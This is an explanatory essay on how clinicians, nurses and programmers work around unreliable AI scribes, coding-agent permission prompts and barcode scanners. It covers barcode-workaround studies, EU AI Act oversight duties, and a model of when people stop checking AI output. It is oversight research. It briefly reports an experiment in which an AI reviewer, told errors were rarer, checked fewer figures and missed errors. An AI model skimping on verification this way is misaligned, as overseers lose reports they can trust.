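# How staff work around unreliable AI tools, and what this does to human oversight

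## What is a workaround, and what oversight does it affect?

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician should then read, correct and sign. Suppose a physician is running forty minutes late. She opens the draft from her last consultation, sees the right patient's name and a plausible plan, and signs after three or four seconds. The system stores her name, the time and the status "reviewed". The draft may well be accurate, but if it gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner, the hospital now has a signed note with that dose and a record that a physician checked it.

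Organisations that use AI assistants rely heavily on a person to check the output and on an audit trail, a stored record of who approved what and when, to show that the check took place. But staff adapt to a tool that sometimes fails, and some of their adaptations remove most of the value of the check and the record while keeping both formally in place. Researchers call this behaviour a workaround, and they had studied it among hospital nurses for years before AI scribes reached the clinic.

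### Workarounds, errors, fraud and overrides

*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies and found that only 17 defined the term. It defines workarounds as behaviours that may differ from what the organisation prescribes or intends, and that get around or temporarily fix a real or perceived hindrance so that the person can reach a goal or reach it more easily. This definition is broad enough to include nurses who break a policy they have never heard of. For questions of oversight, it is more useful to define a workaround as a deliberate departure from the prescribed procedure to get the intended work done. Training can help staff who don't know a rule, but it probably won't remove the reason others have for knowingly going around it.

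On this definition, a physician who reads the draft line by line and still misses the wrong dose has made an error, because she did not mean to depart from the procedure. A physician who signs a note for a consultation that did not happen so that she can bill for it commits fraud, because she is no longer pursuing the procedure's goal. Process-mining researchers, who reconstruct sequences of work from time-stamped records in information systems, exclude mistakes and fraud for the same reasons. Debono and colleagues also excluded malicious violations and misconduct from their review.

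An override means going ahead despite an alert or a missing confirmation, usually with a recorded reason. Many procedures allow this, so an override is not always a workaround. If a physician dismisses a warning about two interacting drugs because the patient has taken both safely for years, and records that reason, she has followed the procedure. If she picks the first reason on the menu to clear the screen, she has worked around the procedure. The two entries can look much alike afterwards. Review records have the same problem, because a careful reading, an honest mistake and a three-second glance can all be recorded as a name, a time and the word "reviewed".

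Some workarounds help. Debono and colleagues describe an electronic prescribing system in which orders to start and to stop a drug looked very similar, so nurses stamped STOP on the paper chart, which may have prevented errors. Users of the same system also wrote new administration times on paper without entering them in the computer, because the software blocked nurses from changing orders. This kept the work moving but left the electronic record wrong. The harm or good done by such practices is less clear than the strong opinions about them suggest. Most of the reviewed studies proposed effects without measuring them. One found that nurses who failed to check a patient's identity were significantly more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug, but none measured a benefit to patient safety.

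### The four links of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its output or use creates a risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a count of signed notes would not show that oversight is effective.

Day-to-day oversight of an AI assistant usually has four steps. The tool produces an output, the operator (the nurse, physician or programmer who uses the tool) verifies it, the system records the verification, and someone later reads the record. The people responsible for each step make many assumptions about the others.

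A supplier can sell a tool whose output often contains mistakes because a professional will read each draft before it is used. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how AI scribes work, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. Such a tool is acceptable only if the professional's checks work. For that, she needs time, expertise and something independent to check the draft against, such as her own memory of the consultation. She may also be relying on the supplier to have removed the worst errors, and on a colleague to catch later whatever she misses.

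Recording is the most mechanical link. The software registers a click or a signature, and the screen's designer assumed that staff would check before clicking. The reader of the record, perhaps a quality manager or an outside auditor, then treats the click as evidence of the check and assumes, usually without thinking, that the person who clicked could have found the error.

These assumptions matter more when the people relying on the records are further from the work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight includes a radiologist correcting the report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers study the tool's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. People in the systemic and compliance roles often see the tool through stored data. If clinicians correct few drafts because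 they barely read them, a manager who looks at the correction rate could conclude that the drafts are good. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Even when staff have the means, they can add to that illusion by clicking to confirm an output they haven't checked.

### The tools

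The best-studied precedent is barcode medication administration, a hospital system meant to ensure that each patient gets the right drug. Normally, the physician's order is already in the computer when the nurse takes the drug to the bedside. She scans the barcode on the patient's wristband, then the one on the drug. The software compares both with the order and warns her if the patient, drug, dose or time does not match. She then gives the drug, and the system records that she gave it. Researchers have found it comparatively easy to observe nurses departing from the verification step, partly because it is a physical act at a particular place.

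AI scribes work in stages, and Kuhn stresses that each stage uses only the output of the one before. A microphone picks up the consultation and the device digitises the sound. Speech-recognition software turns this into a transcript and tries to identify who said what. A language model, the type of AI that generates text, then turns the transcript into a draft note. If the software attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker, the clinician's question can appear in the note as something the patient reported. The clinician is the only participant in this process who was at the consultation, and she remains responsible for what she signs.

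When a clinic uses AI-drafted replies, a patient writes through an online portal and a language model drafts an answer. The clinician edits the draft and sends it, or discards it and writes her own. If there is no separate approval step, pressing "send" serves as the verification. The patient receives the message under the clinician's name.

A coding agent takes instructions in ordinary language, reads and edits the files of a software project, and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Before an action that could do damage, such as deleting files, it typically pauses and displays a permission request. The programmer can allow or refuse that one action, and many products also let her approve a whole class of actions in advance. Because the check comes before the agent acts, a careless approval can take effect within seconds, whereas a careless signature on a clinical note may do no harm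 until somebody acts on it.

### Failures that show and failures that do not

All of these tools fail intermittently, and the operator cannot tell beforehand which use will go wrong. Failures also vary greatly in how easy they are to notice afterwards. A barcode that will not scan is a visible failure, which the nurse notices at once. A silent failure looks like success, as when a fluent, correctly formatted note gives the wrong dose.

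AI scribes are prone to errors that are hard to notice. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five products in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors. Even careful reading of the draft won't reveal a missing allergy unless the clinician remembers that the patient mentioned it. Generated notes can also record a symptom that the patient denied as one the patient has. Kuhn adds that clinicians may not check a note closely enough to find such errors if it reads as though a clinician wrote it. This argument is plausible, but it comes from a narrative review, and Kuhn does not present it as a measured effect.

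Both older tools and AI tools can fail visibly or silently. An AI scribe may return an empty page, which the clinician will notice, and a scanner may accept a mislabelled drug without any warning. But AI tools tend to fail silently more often, which affects where workarounds should appear. In Debono and colleagues' definition, a workaround gets past a hindrance. When a scanner stops working, it becomes a hindrance, and the nurse looks for another way to finish the task. When a scribe fails silently, nothing interrupts the clinician, and the main hindrance is having to review the note before seeing the next patient. We would therefore expect workarounds of AI tools to occur mostly at the verification step. This prediction is made by analogy with the hospital studies and needs testing against what clinicians and programmers do.

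### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as written, the steps set out in procedures and training material, from work as done, the steps staff follow on an ordinary shift. Debono and colleagues give an example from a computerised patient record. Physicians wrote their orders on paper, nurses typed them into the system, and the physicians signed the entries later. Anyone who looked only at the finished record would have seen an order signed by a physician, much as the system's designers intended.

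Signing text that somebody else had entered was a workaround in that hospital, but it is the official procedure with an AI scribe, so oversight depends on what the physician does just before she signs. A deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the tool into use and answers for how staff use it, may write a policy that clinicians review every note in full, but it also sets the appointment schedule. If the schedule leaves no time for review, clinicians can't follow the policy, and oversight designed from the policy alone will miss most of what needs overseeing.

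### What the law expects of deployers

The European Union's AI Act requires much of this arrangement by law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling this awareness. Awareness seems a modest safeguard here, because the physician in the opening example may already know that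 she relies on the drafts too much.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when the useful evidence would be a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

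Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). A 2026 conference paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that current logs usually hold only inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, and so fall short of what Article 12 requires where people and AI work together. It proposes that systems also log oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and one public legal case, so the proposal's practical value is still uncertain.

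Article 14 specifies the form of the check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible in areas such as law enforcement and border control. For other high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 do not specify how long a reviewer should look at an output or what to compare it with.

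None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing Articles 12, 14 or 26. The official text on EUR-Lex sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Deployers of any AI system already have a lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they do not have to guarantee a particular level.

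Many of the tools described here may never fall into the high-risk class. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 treat software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk but exclude transcription tools for emergency calls. A coding agent working on ordinary software could plausibly stay outside the class too, as could a scribe that only drafts notes, unless the scribe qualifies as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Under the draft, a deployer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a clinician's review, because human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification.

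## What did hospitals learn when nurses worked around barcode scanners?

Hospitals that installed barcode scanners in the early 2000s expected the scanners to catch medication errors at the bedside, the last place anyone could catch them, and the database to show that nurses had scanned. Researchers who followed nurses on their rounds found that staff often gave drugs without scanning, and that some recorded scans were of barcodes stuck to a doorjamb.

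### Fifteen ways around a scanner

The most detailed account is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008). Between 2003 and 2006, the researchers studied a 470-bed academic hospital in the American Midwest and the four hospitals of an East Coast health system. They began with separate projects and merged them when they realised they were all seeing the same behaviour.

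The researchers combined five methods. At two of the hospitals they shadowed 31 nurses and made 62 structured observations of drug rounds. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, nurse leaders and IT staff, and sat in on meetings where staff discussed problems with the scanners. At the Midwest hospital they joined a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team goes through a process step by step and lists what could go wrong. The team listed 202 possible failures, 92 of them in the use of the scanning system. Finally, the researchers analysed a month of override records from the East Coast hospitals. They used findings from one method to guide another. For example, nurses typed reasons into the computer that they had never mentioned aloud, and the researchers then knew what to look for on the wards.

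They identified 15 types of workaround, in three groups. The table's last column shows whether they list the override log as a source for each type.

| Group | Workaround | Possible error | Override log a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps omitted | Scanning a drug without looking at the label or the medication list | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| | Physician does not review the electronic record of drugs given | Poor monitoring; wrong drug, dose or route | No |
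| | Giving a drug without reading the instructions for it | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | No |
| | Skipping a second nurse's check, or the second nurse confirms without looking | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| | Not checking for new orders before giving a drug | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| | Not scanning the patient | Wrong patient | Yes |
| | Not scanning the drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time | Yes |
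| Steps out of order | Charting a drug before giving it or seeing the patient swallow it | Dose missed, or not given as recorded | No |
| Unauthorised steps | Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode | Wrong patient | No |
| | Preparing and carrying several patients' drugs at once | Wrong patient | No |
| | Scanning a barcode after separating it from the drug | Wrong drug, dose or route | No |
| | Scanning one package several times | Wrong drug or dose | No |
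| | Taking the scanner into the room and leaving the computer outside | Wrong patient | No |
| | Giving part of a dose and recording all of it | Wrong dose | Yes |
| | Muting the alarms | Wrong patient, drug, dose, route or time | No |

Like Debono and colleagues, Koppel and colleagues define workarounds broadly, so some entries include honest mistakes. For example, nurses missed the instructions for a drug partly because the icon on the screen did not show whether instructions existed or had changed.

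The nurses plainly copied the barcodes on purpose. They stuck extra copies of patients' wristband codes on doorjambs, supply rooms, medication carts and even the scanner itself. Some kept copies on a belt ring or wore several as bangles on a sleeve. A copy scans like the original, and if the nurse picks the right one, the software confirms that the drug is meant for the patient named on that copy. The software cannot detect who is in the bed. This is a substitute check, in which the operator does the required check on something other than the thing that needs checking.

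Scanning one package several times works in a similar way. Suppose a dose is four 50 mg tablets, each in its own package. If the nurse scans one package four times, the computer counts four correct tablets. It will not warn her if one of the other three is a different strength, or a different drug that looks similar.

Nurses charted drugs too early partly because the software prompted them to record a drug as given straight after the scan. They might still have to crush the tablet or assemble an infusion, and then wait for the patient to take it. Many nurses recorded the drug as given before doing this, so if the patient then refused it, the record showed a dose the patient hadn't taken.

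Some nurses muted the alarms because they worried that the noise would disturb patients. A less obvious problem arose when nurses left the computer in the corridor because its cart was too big for the room or had to stay plugged in. They took the scanner into the room and scanned the patient's wristband, as the procedure required, but they could not see the screen that would alert them if they had the wrong patient.

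Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes for 15 workarounds. Twelve causes were organisational, 11 were technological, and the rest involved the task, the patient or the building. Patients chewed their wristbands, batteries failed, and pharmacies sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. Few workarounds had a single cause. The researchers connected failure to scan the drug with 19 of the 31 causes, and slow or awkward scanning procedures with 14 of the 15 workarounds. The medication errors in the table are ones they judged possible. They did not count actual errors or try to establish which causes or workarounds led to the most. Many of the same obstacles persist. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*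 (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) lists missing barcodes, inflexible systems and a poor fit with nurses' workflow.

### What a manager could learn from the log

The log that Koppel and colleagues analysed recorded an override whenever a nurse charted a drug without a confirming scan. The software prompted the nurse for a reason, which she picked from a list or typed in.

Nurses overrode alerts in 33,148 of the 307,698 drug administrations that the four East Coast hospitals recorded in December 2005. In the rest, the software gave no alert, or the nurse responded to it by cancelling or changing the drug. The researchers excluded 1,376 overrides because the reason was ambiguous or the nurse was only catching up on charting, and coded the remaining 31,772, or 10.3% of all administrations. They also report that nurses overrode the patient check on 4.2% of the occasions when they gave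 a patient one or more drugs, although one of the printed counts behind that figure must be wrong.

About 77% of the coded drug overrides (24,620 of 31,772) had only the general reason that the barcode would not scan. That reason did not show whether the problem was with the barcode, the scanner or something else. The next largest category, a missing or unreadable barcode, had 5,062 overrides. Reasons for patient overrides were much more specific. Nurses attributed 3,631 of those 6,035 overrides to a missing or unreadable wristband, and only 318 to a general failure to scan.

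A manager could still use such a log to find where scanning fails. If most of the "would not scan" entries came from one ward or one manufacturer's packaging, she would know where to send someone. Relias Media's *Staff Workarounds Pose Medication Error Risk* describes a health system that noticed an unusual number of scanning events in certain patient rooms, traced them to weak or missing internet connections, and extended its coverage. It didn't have to trust the recorded reasons to find the problem.

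The reasons nurses recorded for not scanning may be unreliable. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, a 2025 study of a London hospital trust, analysed 613,868 drug administrations on five wards in the first 16 months after the trust introduced scanning. On four of the wards, the most common reason for not scanning a drug was "barcode unreadable", accounting for 44% to 75% of entries. It was also the first option on the dropdown menu. During visits to wards in the same trust, an observer saw nurses click past the prompt without trying to scan. Many barcodes probably were unreadable, but nobody could tell from the log how many.

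Koppel and colleagues also warn that counting overrides is a poor way to count workarounds. A nurse who finds a torn barcode, reads the label, checks the order and records the true reason has done what the hospital asked, yet she adds one to the override count. A nurse who scans copies of six patients' barcodes from her sleeve adds none, because every scan produces a match. Koppel and colleagues list the log as a source for only three of their 15 types of workaround, and in two of those the nurse does not scan at all. They learned about copied barcodes, repeated scans and muted alarms by watching staff and talking to them.

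The log does contain evidence that scanning can work. Over a later year, the same four hospitals recorded 23,828 mismatch alerts after which the nurse apparently changed the drug or the patient, nearly four for every thousand times a nurse gave a drug or identified a patient. In London, nurses changed course after 216 of 586 alerts in one month, including 93 of the 114 alerts for the wrong patient's wristband. Not every alert marks an error, since two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose could also trigger one. But the wristband figure suggests that nurses take the warning seriously, and they may miss it if they scan a copy from the doorjamb.

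### What observers saw in four Dutch hospitals

Koppel and colleagues could describe workarounds but not say how common they were. A team in the Netherlands set out to count them between 2014 and 2016, in four of the eight Dutch hospitals that were using barcode systems when the study was planned. In their protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues chose a sample size by assuming that 8% of administrations would involve a workaround.

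After training and a written exam, three pharmacy students observed the nurses. They used disguised observation, in which the nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly why. The observer introduced herself as someone checking how well the ward's medication distribution worked. She noted what the nurse did with each dose, and after the round she compared her notes with the physician's orders and the ward's written procedures. Any departure from those procedures counted as a workaround.

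The observers collected complete records of 5,793 medication administrations by 272 nurses to 1,230 patients. Nurses used workarounds in roughly two thirds of these administrations, about eight times the rate assumed in the study protocol.

Two of the team's papers give different figures for how often workarounds occurred. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports them in 66% of medication administrations, while *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports 62.7%. The later paper gives the count, 3,633 of 5,793, which does come to 62.7%, and cites the earlier paper for it without mentioning the discrepancy. The breakdown by type also supports the lower figure.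 The 2018 paper puts procedural workarounds such as not scanning at all at 36%, failures to scan the patient at 28%, and problems such as scanning several patients' drugs together or ignoring alerts at 11%. Dividing the counts in the 2020 paper by 3,633 gives the same shares. Both papers therefore seem to describe the same set of workarounds, and the 66% is probably a slip or left over from an earlier count. This also means that the 36% is a share of the administrations with a workaround, which is about 23% of all administrations.

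In the 2020 paper, staffing had the strongest association with workarounds. When nurses had six or more patients each, 85% of administrations involved a workaround, compared with 45% when they had five or fewer. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were 5.61 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). In the evening round, from 6 to 10 p.m., 94% of administrations involved a workaround, compared with 54% in the morning, and the adjusted odds ratio was 3.60 (2.11 to 6.14). Drugs not taken by mouth, such as inhalers and injections, also had somewhat higher odds of a workaround.

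The staffing result fits the idea that nurses skip the scan when they are short of time, but differences between hospitals could partly explain it. Nurses had an average of 4 and 5 patients each in two of the hospitals and 6 and 7 in the others, and each hospital had its own software and rules. The statistical model allowed for differences between wards and between nurses, which should reduce this problem. The results by day of the week are less certain. Van der Veen and colleagues report more workarounds on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, which were quiet. But in the raw counts, Sunday had the highest workaround rate of any day, about 70%, and it became the lowest only in the model.

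Nurses with more than two years of experience worked around the scanner about as often as newer colleagues, though the estimate is imprecise. Workaround rates also seemed similar whether a hospital had barcoded nearly all its drugs or somewhat fewer.

### Why 10% and 63% are hard to compare

The two studies are too different for the gap between their figures to show that five out of six workarounds never reach the log. They took place about a decade apart, in different countries and with different software, and they counted different things. Koppel and colleagues counted drugs charted without a confirming scan, while the Dutch observers counted any departure from local procedure. The Dutch category closest to a logged override, procedural workarounds, occurred in about 23% of administrations. That is still more than double the American figure, but the difference is far smaller than the one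 between the overall figures.

A hospital's own rules also affect how many workarounds are counted. According to the protocol of van der Veen and colleagues, when a patient needed several tablets of the same drug, one of the four hospitals required the nurse to scan every tablet, while two others had the nurse scan one and enter the number by hand. In one hospital, if a patient was asleep or away, the nurse was supposed to leave the drugs at the bedside, record them as given, and check at two in the morning. Koppel and colleagues would have called this charting before giving, but in the Dutch study it was correct procedure. A hospital with lax rules could therefore have had a low workaround rate even if its nurses worked in much the same way as nurses elsewhere.

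Logs can also show that workarounds are common. On the busiest London ward, the database showed that nurses scanned only 5.6% of drugs. Missing scans are easy enough to find in a log if someone looks, but it is much harder to tell when a nurse has scanned the wrong object.

Observers can underestimate workarounds because nurses may follow the rules more closely when watched. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* summarises a 2021 Norwegian study by Mulac and colleagues, in which observers watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs on two wards. The nurses did not scan 29% of the drugs or 20% of the wristbands, and more than half of the observations included some departure from policy. One nurse admitted that she did not normally use the scanner and was doing so only while the observers were there. The disguise used in the Dutch study should have reduced this effect but can't have removed it.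 If nurses were on their best behaviour, the true rates are higher than those recorded.

Measuring the gap between log and practice would require watching nurses give a set of doses and then checking the log entries for those same doses. Koppel and colleagues had both kinds of data but used them to identify the types and causes of workarounds. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, a protocol from November 2025, describes plans for both observation and an analysis of alert data at three NHS trusts, which might allow a fairer comparison.

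Scanning can also decline after a hospital introduces it. In London, scanning fell on four of the five wards over the 16 months. On the busiest ward, it fell from about 25% of drugs to about 5%, and on two wards that began above 50%, it halved. Part of this period was during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it was difficult to take a scanner into an isolation room. On the fifth ward, where a senior nurse campaigned for scanning and gave colleagues regular feedback, it rose from under 20% to over 55%. Low scanning rates also occur with established systems and outside Britain. An American burn unit wanted each nurse to scan at least 95% of the time, but *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) reports monthly compliance of 58%, 33% and 50% in early 2024.

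### Did the workarounds cause medication errors?

Van der Veen and colleagues designed the Dutch study mainly to test whether workarounds are associated with medication errors, and found that they are. The odds that an administration contained an error were about three times as high if it also contained a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). With nearly 6,000 administrations and such a narrow interval, chance is unlikely to explain the association.

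The workarounds may not have caused the errors. A nurse with eight patients may skip scans and also make more mistakes, which she might have made even if she had scanned. The researchers planned to adjust for the hospital, the type of ward, the day, the time of the round, the class and number of drugs, and the route. They did not list the number of patients per nurse, which had the strongest association with workarounds. A missing pharmacy delivery could also explain both the workaround and the error, because the nurse would have no drug to scan or give.

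The protocol's definitions of errors and workarounds also overlap. It defines an error as a departure from the prescription or from standard hospital policy, and its examples of workarounds include a nurse who is disturbed and forgets a patient. That is a mistake rather than a deliberate departure from procedure, and it is also an omission, where a patient does not receive a prescribed drug. Omissions made up 78% of the errors. If the observers scored some events as both errors and workarounds, part of the association between the two comes from the scoring. The errors that a scan should catch most directly are drugs that nobody ordered and wrong doses, which made up only 8% and 6% of errors. An odds ratio for those alone would be a better measure of what nurses lose by not scanning.

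Skipping scans probably still causes some errors. The London alerts suggest that an alert about the wrong patient's wristband stops some nurses from giving the drug, and a nurse who skips the scan gets no alert. The size of this effect depends partly on how many errors scanning prevents in ordinary use. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports that the share of administrations with at least one error fell from 19.5% to 15.8% after a Dutch university hospital introduced barcode scanning together with automated packaging of single doses. The study had no control group and can't separate the effects of the two changes, but even if scanning caused the whole drop, most of the errors remained.

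Scanning may also replace older safeguards. Hospital pharmacists interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026) said that scanning saved time, for example by replacing a manual double-check by a colleague. If a hospital has dropped the colleague's check because it has a scanner, a nurse who works around the scan may give a drug that no second person or device has checked.

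## Why do people work around a tool that fails only some of the time?

Most tools work only some of the time. A hospital would soon replace a scanner that never worked, but staff have to keep using one that sometimes fails, and each time they must decide how much effort to put into dealing with a possible failure. Their decision depends heavily on whether they can see the failures.

### Visible failures and apparent success

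When a tool fails visibly, the operator will often bypass it and do the work another way. If an AI scribe returns a blank page, for example, a clinician might type the note herself. This takes extra time and may remove whatever protection the tool gave, but at least she knows that the tool has failed.

When a tool fails without any visible sign, a worker sees a long run of drafts that look right, and checking them starts to feel like wasted time. The worker may then use the drafts without the required review. The temptation to do this grows as the tool seems to get better.

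The same tool can lead a person to work around it at some times and to stop checking its output at others. A physician might type her own notes on Monday because the AI scribe keeps losing its connection, and by Friday be signing its drafts unread because the last thirty were fine. If the deployer repairs the connection, she will probably stop typing her own notes, but she will then have more drafts to sign unread.

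### A simple model of when people check

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. An operator checks an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the output contains a serious error, and d is the chance that checking would find it. L is the loss she would feel if the error got through, and c is the effort checking takes her.

Suppose a physician needs two minutes to review a drafted note properly, and her review would catch half the serious errors. An error that got through would be as bad for her as losing 600 minutes, counting corrections, complaints and worry. She will check as long as she thinks more than about 1 draft in 150 contains a serious error. The table shows how small a change would make her stop.

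| Situation | p | d | L (minutes) | c (minutes) | p × d × L | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the true error rate | 1% | 0.5 | 600 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| She has seen no errors for weeks | 0.5% | 0.5 | 600 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| She is running late | 1% | 0.5 | 600 | 5 | 3 | No |
| The patient bears most of the loss | 1% | 0.5 | 60 | 2 | 0.3 | No |
| The patient's loss is counted in full | 1% | 0.5 | 6,000 | 2 | 30 | Yes |

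The last two rows describe the same draft and the same error. The physician spends her own time on the check, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient, so a check that is well worth making overall may not be worth making for the physician. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general mathematical model. In their model, even a worker with an accurate, unbiased view of how good an AI system is can gain by handing it a task and checking little, while her employer loses. A very small difference in her ability to find errors can also switch her from one way of working to another, so oversight could weaken suddenly.

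### Why experience with the tool can mislead

Operators have to estimate the error rate from what they see, and a low rate is hard to notice. If 1% of drafts are bad, an operator who recognises every bad draft still has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of finding none in the first 50. If she recognises only half of them, that chance rises to about 78%.

A clean record of that length is weak evidence. Someone who checked 50 drafts perfectly and found nothing wrong could be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb for showing that an error rate is below some threshold. The number of clean checks a worker needs is roughly three divided by that threshold. For the physician's threshold of 1 in 150, that is about 450 drafts, all fully checked and all clean. Few people are likely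 to check that many before they become less careful.

Once she relaxes, she also stops learning, because a silent error that she misses looks like one more good draft. It never raises her estimate of p and may lower it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Trust also tended to start high and fall only when participants had evidence of errors.

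The experiment probably overstates the problem for clinicians. The chatbot's answers were meant to persuade, and participants were told not to look anything up, whereas a physician can compare a draft with her memory of the consultation. But she rarely finds out whether she caught every error. If she misses a wrong dose, she may learn of it weeks later or never.

Her first estimate of p may be too low. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on supervising AI agents, cites earlier work in which overly positive descriptions of a system made people think it more reliable. The errors she notices may also mislead her. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed at something easy than when it failed at something hard. A scribe that gets every name and date right might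 therefore seem more trustworthy on doses than it is.

Rare errors are also harder to find, which lowers d. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of the targets as the targets became rarer. In one condition where 10% of images contained a target, they missed more than half of the targets. Serious errors in an AI tool's output may be much rarer than one in ten. So as a tool improves, p and d can both fall, and the case for checking then weakens faster than it would from the lower error rate alone.

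Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model, instead of a person, reviewed AI-written briefs, with nine figures to check in each. When he told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment isolates the effect of a false belief about the error rate, but Lijo says it is not direct evidence about people.

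### How nurses respond to failures they can see

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for good nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were what they called problems, such as missing drugs, equipment or information, and 28 were errors. For 93% of the problems, the nurse got what she needed to continue and did nothing about the cause. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and fetched some from another ward, along with extra sets for her colleagues. Coping with such failures took an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

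Not all of these fixes were workarounds, since fetching linen may not break any rule. But they fit the logic of the model if reporting takes the place of checking. A nurse who traces the shortage to its source spends her own time now, while most of the benefit goes to other people on later shifts.

Tucker and Edmondson also found motives that the model leaves out. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. It is more useful to accept that nurses sometimes work around a problem because they think a good nurse should than to add pride to the model as a benefit. A model that allows such adjustments would fit almost any behaviour.

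In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) studied nurses' workarounds in two Australian hospitals through interviews, focus groups and observation on 91 shifts. Many nurses saw workarounds as both resourceful and unsafe. Some felt that managers tacitly expected them to break policy but would not support them if something went wrong. One nurse, whom the researcher had seen using workarounds, said in an interview that she never used them, then agreed in a group discussion that they were a normal part of the job.

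Policy required two nurses to go to the bedside for certain drugs. One nurse said that if they did this for every intravenous drug, other patients would die because they would not get their medication in time. But she said a second nurse always went to the bedside for the more complex or dangerous drugs. This roughly fits the model, since she kept the check where p or L was high. Her account also shows that a check burdens waiting patients as well as the nurse, so it is unfair to treat every skipped check as a nurse saving herself trouble.

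Checking can also strain relations between colleagues. One nurse took it as a sign of trust and respect when a colleague signed as a witness without coming to the bedside. A colleague who insisted on watching might have seemed to doubt her. In their 2013 review, Debono and colleagues listed collegiality and the wish to appear competent among the influences on workarounds.

Worry about appearances could also push nurses the other way, towards speed. At one of the Australian hospitals, an alert for overdue medication appeared beside the patient's name, and colleagues could easily work out who was responsible. Nurses there described it as a sign that they had failed. At the other hospital, staff saw the alert only after opening the patient's chart, and generally treated it as a reminder. Teams at the second hospital also shared patients, so the alert's placement may not fully explain the difference.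 Still, a deployer that makes lateness more visible than poor checking should expect staff to save time by checking less carefully.

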